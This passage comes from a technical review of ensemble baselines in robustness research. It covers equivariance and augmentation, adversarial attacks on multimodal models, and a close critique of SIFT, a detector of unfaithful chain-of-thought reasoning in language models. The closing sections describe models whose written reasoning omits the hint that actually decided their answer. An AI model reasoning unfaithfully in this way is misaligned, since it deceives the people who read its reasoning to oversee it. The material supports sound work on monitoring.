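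Same-type pairs are also missing for iWildCam, where they would bear most directly on the DomainBed results. At new camera locations, the standard model scored 61.1%, CORAL scored 63.0%, and averaging the two without calibration gave 65.3%. Arpit and colleagues found that averaging standard models gained more than CORAL's penalty did, so two standard models might have done as well as the mixed pair, but iWildCam was not among the six datasets.

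### Adversarially trained networks

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) had run the same three kinds of pair in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, with networks trained to resist adversarial attack. They had reason to expect these networks and standard ones to complement each other. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 71.5%, but it also made the network rely less on fine texture and more on large shapes. On images whose texture had been replaced by that of a painting, the adversarially trained network scored 11.1% and the standard one 6.9%.

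In one experiment, two pretrained networks were joined at the last layer and trained together, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, for 30 epochs on each of ten datasets. The pair that mixed a standard and a robust network beat both kinds of single network on most datasets. That result alone would suggest that standard and robust features complement each other.

The results for same-type pairs weaken that conclusion. Two standard networks tended to be the most accurate pair on datasets with larger images, such as photographs of food, flowers and dogs, while two adversarially trained networks tended to be best on datasets with small images, such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The mixed pair came close to the best pair on every dataset, so it was a safe choice when it was not known which kind of network would suit the data. However, it had no clear advantage over the better same-type pair.

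Itazuri and colleagues conclude that the mixed pair learns features that do not depend on image resolution. Their datasets also differ in subject and size, from about 1,000 training images of flowers to 1.3 million in ImageNet, so resolution may not explain the result. They measured ordinary accuracy after training on each dataset, not how the pairs compare on shifted or attacked images.

### A fragile member under attack

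Deliberate attacks are a harder test for a mixture than natural shifts. An attacker can change an image to make the more fragile member confidently wrong, much as misleading backgrounds do in Waterbirds. If the standard model then gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and the robust model still gives it 0.80, their average is 0.405, so the ensemble is wrong in a two-class problem. Temperatures chosen on ordinary images cannot prevent this.

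The members can differ greatly in how well they withstand attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied models in which a vision encoder converts an image into features, and a language model uses those features to describe the image or answer questions about it. With a standard encoder, the average captioning score, which measures similarity to captions written by people, fell from 100.3 on clean images to 1.1 under the strongest attack. With an encoder pretrained on attacked images and their captions, it fell from 96.1 to 41.6.

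When Malik and colleagues kept the standard encoder and trained the rest of the system on attacked images, the language model could not make up for the fragile encoder. The clean captioning score dropped to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack stayed close to zero. A system that combines a standard encoder with a robust one may therefore be only about as robust as the weaker encoder if the attacker can target the whole system. A test would again need a pair of robust encoders for comparison, to separate the effect of mixing encoders from the effect of having two.

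### Matching language models on accuracy

Same-type pairs are harder to define when every member is a different model, as in many ensembles of language models. Researchers can instead compare a diverse ensemble with less diverse ones whose members are equally accurate. Tieman and Markou did this with 38 language models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) and found that the ensembles have to be matched on more than average accuracy.

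They measured diversity from the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 answers per prompt from each model. Their measure starts from how well two answers compress together. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the compressed lengths of two answers, with $L_1$ the smaller, and let $L_{12}$ be the compressed length of both answers joined end to end. The distance between them is

$$d=\frac{L_{12}-L_1}{L_2}$$

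If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Some of this distance reflects only the answers' length and choice of characters. Tieman and Markou therefore repeat the calculation after shuffling the bytes of each answer, and keep only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance does not predict. The remainder depends on how the answers are organised.

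They then scored all 501,942 possible ensembles of five models for diversity and selected the 200 most diverse. They tested these on ten benchmarks of questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions. The selection used only the open-ended answers, so the benchmark results could not influence the diversity scores.

To compare each selected ensemble with equally capable ones, Tieman and Markou matched ensembles on their members' mean accuracy and on the mean gap in accuracy between pairs of members. In their analysis of shared failures, they first looked for matches within half a standard deviation on both measures, then widened the range, up to two standard deviations, until they had at least 50. They then used a regression to adjust for the remaining differences.

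They included the gap because a check had shown that matching on mean accuracy alone credited diversity with an effect of the spread in accuracy. They give no figures for this check, but simple arithmetic shows how such an effect can arise. If two models have a mean accuracy of $a$, differ in accuracy by $g$ and make independent errors, the probability that both are wrong is

$$(1-a)^2-\frac{g^2}{4}$$

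If two models make independent errors and each has 70% accuracy, both are wrong on 9% of questions. If one instead has 90% accuracy and the other 50%, their mean accuracy is the same, but both are wrong on only 5%. This reduction comes from the difference in accuracy, not from more independent errors. If diverse ensembles also tend to have members with unequal accuracy, a comparison that ignores this difference will exaggerate the benefit of diversity.

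Even with both measures matched, diversity helped when the five models voted and an answer needed at least three votes. The table gives the results per 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched ensembles | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Most diverse ensembles | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in wrong answers is 0.35 to 2.17 per 100 questions. About a third of the reduction came from questions that no longer had a majority answer, and the rest came from additional correct answers.

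Evidence is weaker on the worst kind of failure, where all the members give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou also measured how often this happened when all five members were wrong, corrected for chance. It happened less often on average in the diverse ensembles, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Both groups in this study consist of five different models, so comparing them helps to choose between mixtures but doesn't show whether any mixture beats the strongest model on its own. Tieman and Markou collected five answers to each benchmark question from every model, which would be enough to compare the diverse ensembles with a vote among five answers from the best single model.

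## Equivariant architectures and ensembles trained on transformed data

An ensemble of standard models is a good control only if it lacks the mechanism that the robustness layer adds. When the layer builds in a symmetry, such as rotation, the ensemble may have learned the same symmetry from its training data. Researchers train most image classifiers on altered copies of images, usually mirrored or cropped and sometimes rotated. Averaging several networks trained this way can produce nearly the same invariance as the layer, and a tie is then weak evidence about whether the layer's invariance is useful.

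### Two ways to handle a rotation

There are four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, counting the one that leaves the image as it is. A network $f$ is equivariant to them if, for every image $x$ and every rotation $g$,

$$f(gx)=g\,f(x)$$

On the right, $g$ acts on the output. It leaves a class label unchanged, so a classifier has to be invariant.

An ordinary convolutional layer does not satisfy this equation, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges misses the same edges once the image has turned. An equivariant layer applies every filter in all four orientations and produces four feature maps per filter instead of one. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four maps change places. For example, if the four orientations respond to some detail with 5, 1, 0 and 2, they respond to it with 2, 5, 1 and 0 after the turn. Later layers preserve this pattern,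 and the last one takes the maximum or the sum over all orientations and positions, which a turn cannot change. The symmetry holds for any weights, so training cannot destroy it. In the first layer, the four orientations share weights, so the layer does four times the computation with no extra parameters.

Data augmentation changes the training data but not the architecture. *Full augmentation* adds every rotated copy of every training image, so 1,000 images become 4,000. *Random augmentation* picks a new rotation each time an image is used in training. With either method, the network learns to treat the training images and their rotated copies alike, but it isn't guaranteed to do the same for an unfamiliar image.

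Both approaches assume that the task has the symmetry. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half turns will confuse some 6s and 9s.

### Equivariance from averaging

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that averaging the predictions of networks trained with data augmentation can make their approximate equivariance exact. With full augmentation, infinitely wide networks and infinitely many members, the ensemble is equivariant throughout training and for every input, including out-of-distribution inputs. Gerken and Kessel call this equivariance emergent because the individual members are not equivariant.

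Their proof uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a function $\Theta(x,x')$ that measures how strongly a training step on image $x'$ changes the prediction for image $x$. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed during training. With squared error as the loss, the ensemble's prediction after training time $t$ is

$$\bar f_t(x)=\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\,\Theta^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\right)\mathcal Y$$

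where $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ are the training images and labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Theta$ on its own is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training images. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels. For a fully connected network, turning both images by the same angle leaves the kernel value unchanged, so turning the test image has the same effect as turning all the training images the other way. After full augmentation, this only reorders the training set, because every turned copy is already in it with the same label. The sum contains the same terms as before, and the prediction stays the same. Gerken and Kessel extend the argument to convolutional and graph networks, and to outputs that should turn with the image.

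The theorem guarantees consistency but not accuracy. Before training, the infinite ensemble predicts zero for every input because the random networks' outputs cancel out, so its predictions are perfectly invariant but useless. A trained ensemble may likewise be wrong in the same way on all four rotations of an OOD input.

### A proof for networks of ordinary width

Real networks are not infinitely wide, and their kernels change during training. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width. Their theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method with small random batches, as well as random augmentation and continuous symmetries such as rotation by any angle. The ensemble must still be infinitely large. The proof has three steps:

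1. The initial weights have a symmetric distribution. If someone rotates the filters of a randomly initialised network, the result is another starting point with the same probability. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance have this property.
2. Training preserves the symmetry. Running a network on a rotated image is equivalent to running a network with correspondingly rotated weights on the original image. The augmented data contain all rotations equally, so they favour neither network. With full augmentation, two networks that start as rotated versions of each other therefore remain so throughout training. With random augmentation the same holds for the distribution of possible training runs.
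3. Averaging cancels the individual deviations. Whatever one network predicts for the rotated image, an equally probable network predicts for the original, so the two averages are equal.

For example, suppose the symmetry swaps the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the only training example is (1, 1) with the label 1. One member starts with the weights (0.9, −0.3). Gradient descent raises both by 0.2 and stops at (1.1, −0.1), where the loss is zero. The member then predicts 1.1 for the new input (1, 0) and −0.1 for its swapped version (0, 1), which is far from invariant, and more training won't change this. A member was equally likely to start at (−0.3, 0.9), in which case it would predict −0.1 for (1, 0) and 1.1 for (0, 1). The average of the two members' predictions is 0.5 for both inputs.

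Averaging alone would not have produced this result. Training only on (1, 0), without its swapped copy, would move $w_1$ to 1 and leave $w_2$ at its random starting value, which averages zero across the ensemble. The ensemble would therefore predict 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1).

The argument also requires that the architecture allow the rotated weights. An ordinary square filter meets this condition because it is still a square filter after rotation. A filter with some but not all corners fixed at zero fails the condition because rotation can move a nonzero weight into one of those corners. The activation functions and pooling steps must also commute with the rotation. Nordenfors and Flinth argue that nearly all common architectures meet the condition on the weights.

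### How many members are enough

Gerken and Kessel give a bound for finite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. If the members' predictions for an input have variance $\Sigma$, the average of $M$ members lies within $\delta$ of the infinite ensemble with probability $1-\epsilon$ when

$$M>-\frac{2\Sigma}{\delta^2}\ln\left(\sqrt{\pi}\,\epsilon\right)$$

Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average should be within 0.05 of the limit with 95% probability. The bound then requires 78 members. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises the number to 311. The predictions for an image and its rotated copy can deviate in opposite directions, so the difference between them can be twice the tolerance.

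Because the variance of an average falls as $1/M$, the typical deviation from invariance of an ensemble of $M$ networks falls as $1/\sqrt M$. Four members halve it, and 100 reduce it to a tenth. The usual baseline of four or five networks trained with augmentation is therefore more invariant than its members but well short of the theorem's limit.

Continuous symmetries add a second error because full augmentation can cover only finitely many angles. Gerken and Kessel prove that the infinite ensemble's deviation from invariance is at most proportional to the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one in the training data. That distance is 45 degrees with four evenly spaced rotations and 11.25 degrees with 16.

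### Tests of the theorem

Gerken and Kessel first tested the prediction on the Ising model, a model of magnetism from physics. Its state is a grid of +1s and −1s, here five by five, and its energy depends on which neighbours match, so quarter turns leave the energy unchanged. They trained fully connected networks to predict the energy from 128 grids and all their rotations. They then tested the networks on grids of random numbers with a standard deviation of 20, far outside the training data. Across the four rotations of such a grid, a single network's predictions varied by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%. The largest ensembles had 10,000 members, so this matches the simple rule, which gives $82\%/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.82\%$.

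A second experiment compared ensembles with equivariant architectures. Gerken and Kessel trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 4, 8 or 16 rotations. They tested the networks on handwritten digits and counted how many rotated versions of a digit got the same class as the original. Their counts include the original, which always matches. The table leaves out the original and gives the remaining matches as percentages.

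| | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation without an ensemble | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Ensemble with augmentation | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| Equivariant network (E2CNN) | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Canonicalised network | 100 | 92 | 76 |

The canonicalised network predicts how far an image has been rotated and undoes the rotation before classifying it. Both this network and E2CNN handle quarter turns exactly. Smaller rotations require interpolation between pixels, which breaks the symmetry slightly, and for these the ensemble does as well as the network designed to be equivariant.

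Gerken and Kessel report that all the methods had roughly the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the ensemble's advantage in consistency. They give the number of members as 100 in the main text but ten in the appendix, a difference that matters to anyone who can train only ten. The test cannot measure accuracy, since a digit has no correct clothing class.

With 16 training rotations, the ensemble also kept the same prediction for more than 90% of randomly chosen angles. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, even ensembles of five were more consistent than their members. In a regression task where the output should rotate with the input, the ensemble was about ten times closer to equivariance than a single network.

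Nordenfors and Flinth tested their condition on the architecture by training three ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits rotated by random quarter turns. The first ensemble used filters whose permitted positions form a symmetric pattern. The other two used an asymmetric pattern, which breaks the condition, and only one of them had symmetric initial weights. The table gives the percentage of rotated copies that were assigned the same class as the original. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities for a photograph and its rotated copies, which is zero for a perfectly invariant model.

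| Filters | Initial weights | Digits | Greyscale photographs | Divergence, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Symmetric | 99 | 96 | 0.03 |
| Asymmetric | Symmetric | 99 | 94 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric | Asymmetric | 97 | 89 | 0.51 |

The order is the one expected from the theorem, but Nordenfors and Flinth describe the experiments as "not conclusive". The two ensembles with asymmetric filters come close to invariance even though it isn't guaranteed for them. This may be because small filters violate the condition only slightly. The gap between symmetric and asymmetric filters grew when they enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, which supports this explanation. The third ensemble also became more invariant during training, although the theorem guarantees only that a symmetric distribution stays symmetric.

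With only ten members, the ensembles were much less invariant, especially on the photographs, and the three designs were hard to tell apart. This suggests that a baseline of ordinary size has only part of the invariance that the theorem predicts, unless the individual networks are already close to invariant.

### Interpreting a tie with an augmented ensemble

If a network with an equivariant layer and an ensemble of standard models trained on augmented data reach the same accuracy on rotated images, accuracy alone can't show why. The layer may have helped only as much as averaging would, with invariance playing no part, or both systems may be invariant and do well for that reason.

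Researchers can test whether an ensemble trained on rotated images has itself become invariant by measuring how consistent predictions are under rotation, separately for the members and for the ensemble. If single augmented networks give the same prediction on 80% of rotated copies, the ensemble on 95% and the equivariant network on 100%, then the ensemble has gained most of the equivariant network's invariance and no longer controls for it. If the ensemble stays near 80% and still matches the equivariant network's accuracy, invariance is probably not what limits accuracy on this test. The comparison also needs an ensemble trained without augmentation, because averaging alone makes predictions somewhat more consistent, as Park and Kim showed with shifted images.

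If the equivariant network is more accurate than the unaugmented ensemble, then some form of invariance helps, whether it comes from the architecture or from augmentation. Comparing the network with the augmented ensemble tests whether building the symmetry in works better than learning it from data. Researchers who report only the second comparison could find a tie and wrongly conclude that invariance doesn't help.

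Another test uses transformations that the equivariant layer covers and the augmentation doesn't. An equivariant network for eight rotations should handle a 45-degree turn nearly as well as a 90-degree one. An ensemble trained only on quarter turns has a guarantee only for quarter turns. If the two systems tie at 90 degrees and the ensemble falls behind at 45, augmentation probably explains the tie. A further test uses transformations that neither system covers, such as a change of scale. If the equivariant network also does better there, something other than its rotational symmetry is contributing.

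Researchers can also make a standard network exactly invariant by averaging its predictions for all four rotations of the test image, since rotating the image only changes the order of those predictions. This takes four forward passes, as many as an ensemble of four, but only one trained network. It is a form of the test-time augmentation that Ashukha and colleagues compared with ensembles. Including it would show whether exact invariance helps more than averaging over seeds at the same inference compute.

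The theorem does not apply directly to every ensemble of augmented networks. In the ensembles that Arpit and colleagues tested on DomainBed, all members started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the new final layer. One fixed starting point is not a symmetric distribution unless the pretrained network is symmetric. The members might still become more invariant during fine-tuning, as the networks with asymmetric initial weights did, but this has to be measured.

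### Unseen angles and unseen radii

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested ensembles along one direction that a built-in symmetry covers and one that it doesn't. The networks had to learn the function $1/r^2$, where $r$ is a point's distance from the origin. The generic ensemble used networks without a built-in symmetry. The invariant ensemble's models computed $r$ exactly and learned only how the output depends on $r$.

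At angles missing from the training data, the invariant ensemble's error barely changed, from 0.049 to 0.046. At radii outside the training range, its error was 4.88, about twice the generic ensemble's 2.42. The learned part of the invariant model receives the radius but not the angle, so a new angle cannot cause an error there. A study could therefore mistake the symmetry for general robustness if it tested only new angles, or judge it harmful if it tested only new radii.

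The generic ensemble also gave little warning of its errors at unseen radii, because its members' disagreement was only 0.09 times the size of their error. Rocha and colleagues explain that networks with the common ReLU activation continue in straight lines outside the training range, and here they all continued in the same direction, so averaging could not remove the error. Rotating the training points would not help either, since rotation does not change their radii.

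The experiment does not include an ensemble of generic networks trained on rotated points. By the theorem, a large one should be almost as consistent as the invariant ensemble at new angles but still fail at new radii.

### Five seeds, compared but not averaged

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained networks to predict how objects move and used the predictions to plan actions. In one test, a controller had to push a simulated block to a target angle, first in orientations like those in the training data and then in new ones. Across five independently trained models, the error in the block's angle fell by 1.0 degrees in the new orientations for the equivariant network and rose by 9.6 degrees for the standard one.

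Wang used the five seeds to check that the difference did not come from one lucky training run. Wang did not average the models' predictions, so this repeats the comparison of C with A across seeds and does not show how an ensemble of five standard networks would have done. Extra capacity is still an unlikely explanation for the difference, because in the block-pushing tests the equivariant network had 3,360 parameters and the standard one had 18,952.

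The equivariant network's prediction error is the same in every orientation because its prediction is designed to rotate with the scene. If the true outcome rotates the same way, the distance between the two doesn't change. For control performance to be constant too, the planner must have the same symmetry. But a constant error can still be large. In a test with three-dimensional objects and 512 training examples, the equivariant network's error was 0.43 in all orientations, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The standard network's error was 0.22 in familiar orientations and 3.15 across all rotations, so it was the better model for uses limited to familiar orientations.

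Wang did train ensembles, but to measure how much their members disagree. Each had five predictors that shared one encoder. Rotating an object together with the action applied to it did not change disagreement among the equivariant predictors, but multiplied disagreement among the standard ones by 6.38. Stretching the object, which gives it a new shape, multiplied disagreement by 1.54 for the equivariant predictors and 1.71 for the standard ones. Disagreement in the standard ensemble therefore increased far more for a familiar shape in a new orientation than for an unfamiliar shape.

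The standard networks in these comparisons were trained without rotated data. When Wang added rotations from the whole group, most of their disadvantage disappeared. Without augmentation, the median ratio over five seeds of their prediction error in the worst unseen orientations to their error in familiar ones was about 13 in a two-dimensional test and 17 in a three-dimensional one. With augmentation, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. In a control task with three seeds, the augmented network's error was still 7.1% higher in new orientations, while the equivariant network's error was the same in both. Averaging a few augmented networks might remove much of the remaining gap, but Wang did not test this.

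## Detectors of unfaithful reasoning in language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to check how a model reached its conclusion. The check works only if the text is *faithful*, meaning that the reasoning it describes produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can be unfaithful. A hint in the prompt changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. A *faithfulness detector* is a second, usually much smaller model that judges whether a piece of written reasoning, called a *trace*, is faithful.

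A detector should give the same result when a trace is reworded or translated. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors for this invariance in *SIFT* and trained a new one, also called SIFT, to have it. They also built ensembles, unlike Wang, who compared five seeds without averaging them. They concluded that averaging four copies of an ordinary detector works almost as well as SIFT. Their tables only partly support this, and some of the figures are inconsistent with one another.

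### The test traces

Nobody can directly observe whether a reasoning trace is faithful, so Mohammad and colleagues based their labels partly on how they made the traces and partly on expert audits. For example, they labeled a trace unfaithful if they had added a hint that decided the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. They had two language models answer each of 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning under ten conditions, and kept 14,996 of the 15,000 traces. Traces from the same question are related, so the effective sample is closer to 750.

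The tests cover ten kinds of shift. Seven should leave faithfulness unchanged: rewording, reordering independent steps, presenting a hint differently, translating, changing how long the model may reason, switching models, and switching subjects. The other three should reverse it: adding a decisive hint, making the reasoning mention such a hint, and cutting the reasoning short.

Mohammad and colleagues also report results for eight model architectures. Six are open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and two are older commercial models, Claude-3 and GPT-4o. When they trained SIFT on one model's traces and tested it on another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Two models account for all 15,000 traces, and they don't explain where the traces from the additional models come from.

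### How SIFT works

At every layer and for every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. SIFT reads the whole grid of hidden states, which Mohammad and colleagues call a trajectory, and summarises it with four kinds of measurement:

- how far the hidden state moves from one layer to the next
- how far it moves from one step of the text to the next
- whether states in the first half of the text already point towards the final answer
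- how much the model's attention to earlier text changes between steps

A small network turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold means "faithful". Training adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is the penalty from invariant risk minimisation, with each kind of harmless change treated as a separate domain. The other uses a second network, trained to predict from SIFT's features which change a trace has undergone, and pushes SIFT to learn features that make this prediction difficult.

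SIFT can also abstain on traces that look too different from its training data. Mohammad and colleagues set the cut-off so that its error rate on the remaining traces should stay below 25%.

Five existing types of detector serve as baselines for SIFT. Two use only the language model's behaviour, such as whether it mentions a hint or changes its answer when someone edits the reasoning. If a faithful and an unfaithful model respond identically to every such test, these detectors must give both the same score. This is a reason to look at hidden states, though they may not reveal the difference either. The other three use internal information. One of these, the *instance-level* detector, also uses behaviour and was the strongest baseline.

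### Scoring invariance

The *invariance violation rate*, or IVR, is the probability that a harmless change to a trace $c$ reverses the detector's verdict $\hat\phi$:

$$\mathrm{IVR}=\Pr\left[\hat\phi(c')\ne\hat\phi(c)\right]$$

Here $c'$ is the changed trace. An accurate detector can still have a high IVR if many of its scores lie close to the threshold. Suppose the scores have a normal distribution centred on the threshold, and a harmless change moves each score up or down by half a standard deviation. About 38% of the scores lie within half a standard deviation of the threshold, and half of those cross it, so the IVR is about 19%.

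A detector that calls every trace faithful has an IVR of zero. Mohammad and colleagues therefore also measure *alteration sensitivity*, or AS, the probability that the verdict changes correctly when faithfulness itself changes. They combine both with the coverage $\kappa$, the share of traces that the detector judges, in a meta-faithfulness score:

$$\mathrm{MFS}=\kappa\cdot\frac{2(1-\mathrm{IVR})\,\mathrm{AS}}{(1-\mathrm{IVR})+\mathrm{AS}}$$

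A detector with an IVR of 0.20 and an AS of 0.70 scores 0.75 if it judges every trace and 0.375 if it judges half of them. The score cannot exceed the coverage $\kappa$, because the fraction that multiplies $\kappa$ is at most 1.

### The comparison with an ensemble

Mohammad and colleagues trained each detector with four seeds and averaged the resulting probabilities. With the instance-level detector as the baseline, their results fill every cell of the four-cell design.

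| | MFS |
|---|---|
| A: one instance-level detector | 0.67 |
| B: four instance-level detectors | 0.71 |
| C: one SIFT | 0.72 |
| D: four SIFTs | 0.76 |

They write in the abstract that SIFT's advantage "vanishes against ensembles". That refers to C minus B, which is 0.01. SIFT leads by 0.05 between ensembles of equal size, the same as between single detectors. Taken at face value, the table shows that averaging and SIFT's changes improve the score separately.

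The abstract also says that a four-seed ensemble of "any detector" comes within 0.01 of SIFT. This is true only of the instance-level detector. An ensemble of hidden-state probes scored 0.70, an ensemble of the detectors that edit the reasoning scored 0.68, and an ensemble of *attribution-consistency* detectors, which check how stable the model's attention is, scored 0.52.

C and B do at least take similar amounts of time per trace. Mohammad and colleagues measured 225 milliseconds for SIFT, most of it spent extracting hidden states, and 232 for an ensemble of four baseline detectors. SIFT took 300 minutes to train and the ensemble took 180. A practitioner who needs a verdict on every trace could reasonably prefer the ensemble, but this doesn't mean SIFT's invariance training achieves nothing.

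### The effect of abstention

SIFT abstains on 51% of traces, while the baselines judge all of them. The traces it skips are harder. They average 412 tokens, compared with 287 for the traces it judges, and the language model got the answer right in 48% of the skipped traces and 67% of the judged ones. Translations and switches to another model make up 80% of the skipped traces but 28% of the judged ones.

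Skipping hard cases lowers the IVR without making a detector more invariant. A detector that reverses its verdict on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard pairs has an IVR of 20% if there are equally many of each. If it abstains on the hard pairs, its IVR falls to 5%. If its AS stays at 0.70, its MFS rises from 0.75 to 0.81 without the coverage factor but falls to 0.40 with it.

Applying the published formula to the published components shows how much depends on this factor.

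| Detector | IVR | AS | Coverage | MFS, reported | MFS, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of hints | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Edits to the reasoning | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Instance-level | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Attribution-consistency | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| SIFT | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

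Only attribution-consistency's reported score matches the formula. SIFT's reported 0.72 is impossible at 49% coverage. The formula ranks SIFT last, but without the coverage factor SIFT would score 0.82 and rank first. Elsewhere, Mohammad and colleagues list 0.72 as SIFT's score without abstention. That would remove the conflict with the coverage limit, but 0.72 still doesn't match the formula.

The comparison is fairer when both detectors classify the same share of traces. At 70% coverage, Mohammad and colleagues report an MFS of 0.64 for SIFT and 0.62 for its rival, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). They call the rival an ensemble in the introduction but a single instance-level detector in the appendix. A second experiment supports the appendix, since one such detector scored 0.62 and four scored 0.66. The same p-value also appears beside a comparison of error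 rates (7.7% for SIFT and 11.0% for the instance-level detector), so it may not refer to the MFS. It is therefore unclear whether anyone tested the difference between SIFT and an ensemble for significance at equal coverage.

The two detectors had equal coverage but may have judged different traces, because each skipped the 30% it was least confident about. Scoring both on the traces that neither skipped would separate better verdicts from a better choice of cases.

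The second experiment has a good design. It crosses two architectures with two kinds of training and two ensemble sizes, always at 70% coverage.

| Architecture | Training | One seed | Four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Instance-level | Invariance penalties | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SIFT | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SIFT | Invariance penalties | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Averaging adds 0.04 in every row. The penalties add 0.02 to the instance-level detector and 0.03 to SIFT, with or without averaging. But the MFS can't exceed 0.70 at this coverage, so the last ensemble would need to have no violations and respond correctly to every real change to get its score. Its confidence interval extends to 0.72, which is above the maximum. These scores can't have come from the published formula either. If they were reliable, they would be good evidence that invariance training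 does something an ensemble cannot, since it keeps the architecture fixed.

### Seeds or shift

According to the paper, over 80% of detectors' instability comes from random seeds and less than 20% from distribution shift. If so, researchers should spend more effort on averaging and less on invariance.

To estimate the split, Mohammad and colleagues counted two events. In the first, which they call $S$, two seeds of a detector disagree about the original trace. In the second, $T$, one seed gives different verdicts for the original and the changed trace. They define the raw instability as the probability of either event:

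$$\Pr[S\text{ or }T]=\Pr[S]+\Pr[T]-\Pr[S\text{ and }T]$$

The first term on the right is the seed part and the second is the shift part. They report almost no overlap, so the two parts add up to the total. The last column of the table gives the raw rate after averaging four seeds, where they report it.

| Detector | Raw rate | Seed part | Shift part | Seed share | Raw rate, four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
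| Mentions of hints | 0.310 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 30% | – |
| Edits to the reasoning | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.196 | 30% | 0.238 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 30% | 0.214 |
| Instance-level | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 30% | 0.229 |
| Attribution-consistency | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.050 | 82% | 0.241 |
| SIFT | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 27% | 0.078 |

The 80% figure holds for one of the six detectors. In the other five, most of the instability comes from shift. The first four also have seed shares of exactly 30.0%, which would be unlikely if each had been measured separately.

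The absence of overlap is also hard to believe. Verdicts flip most easily when the score is near the threshold, so a trace whose verdict flips between seeds should be more likely than others to flip under a shift. Even if the two events were independent, they would coincide for 0.232 × 0.050, or 1.2%, of attribution-consistency's traces, but Mohammad and colleagues report 0.03%. They write elsewhere that they counted the two kinds of flip on separate pairs, in which case the overlap is zero by construction.

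There is a problem with the definition too. By the original formula, the IVR compares two verdicts of the same detector, which is event $T$ alone. Attribution-consistency would then have an IVR of 0.050 and SIFT one of 0.074, so SIFT would be the less invariant of the two. Yet the reported 64% reduction in violations comes from comparing their raw rates, 0.282 and 0.102. (Mohammad and colleagues call this a reduction over the best baseline, but the hidden-state probe has the lowest raw rate of the five. Compared with that, the reduction is 59%.)

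The ensembles provide a rough check of the split between the seed and shift parts of the instability. Averaging four seeds halves the random spread in scores, so it should roughly halve the seed part and leave the shift part unchanged. For the instance-level detector, this predicts 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23, which matches the measured 0.229. The predictions for the hidden-state probe and the detector that edits the reasoning are just as close. For attribution-consistency, the prediction is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, far below the measured 0.241. Its instability fell by 15%, the same as for the detectors with a 30% seed share, which suggests that shift causes most of its instability too.

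### The registered predictions

Mohammad and colleagues preregistered five predictions and, to their credit, report that three failed. The first was that instability would be at least 0.25. They applied this threshold only to the shift part, where no detector reaches it. The second was that SIFT would beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.10 on the MFS. They attribute the failure to the ensemble, but SIFT led a single detector by only 0.05, so the prediction would have failed without the ensemble too. The third was that SIFT could keep its error rate below 25% while judging at least 60% of traces. It judged only 50% within that limit, and reaching 61% meant allowing an error rate of 30%.

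The two successful predictions also have weaknesses. One was that existing detectors would lose at least 0.15 AUROC under shift. The reported loss is the worst of three shifts for most detectors but the average of the three for attribution-consistency. Averaged over the three shifts, the hidden-state probe and the instance-level detector lose only 0.12 and 0.13. The evidence for the other prediction, that detectors would often disagree, comes from a single pair of detectors.

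### How much weight the paper can bear

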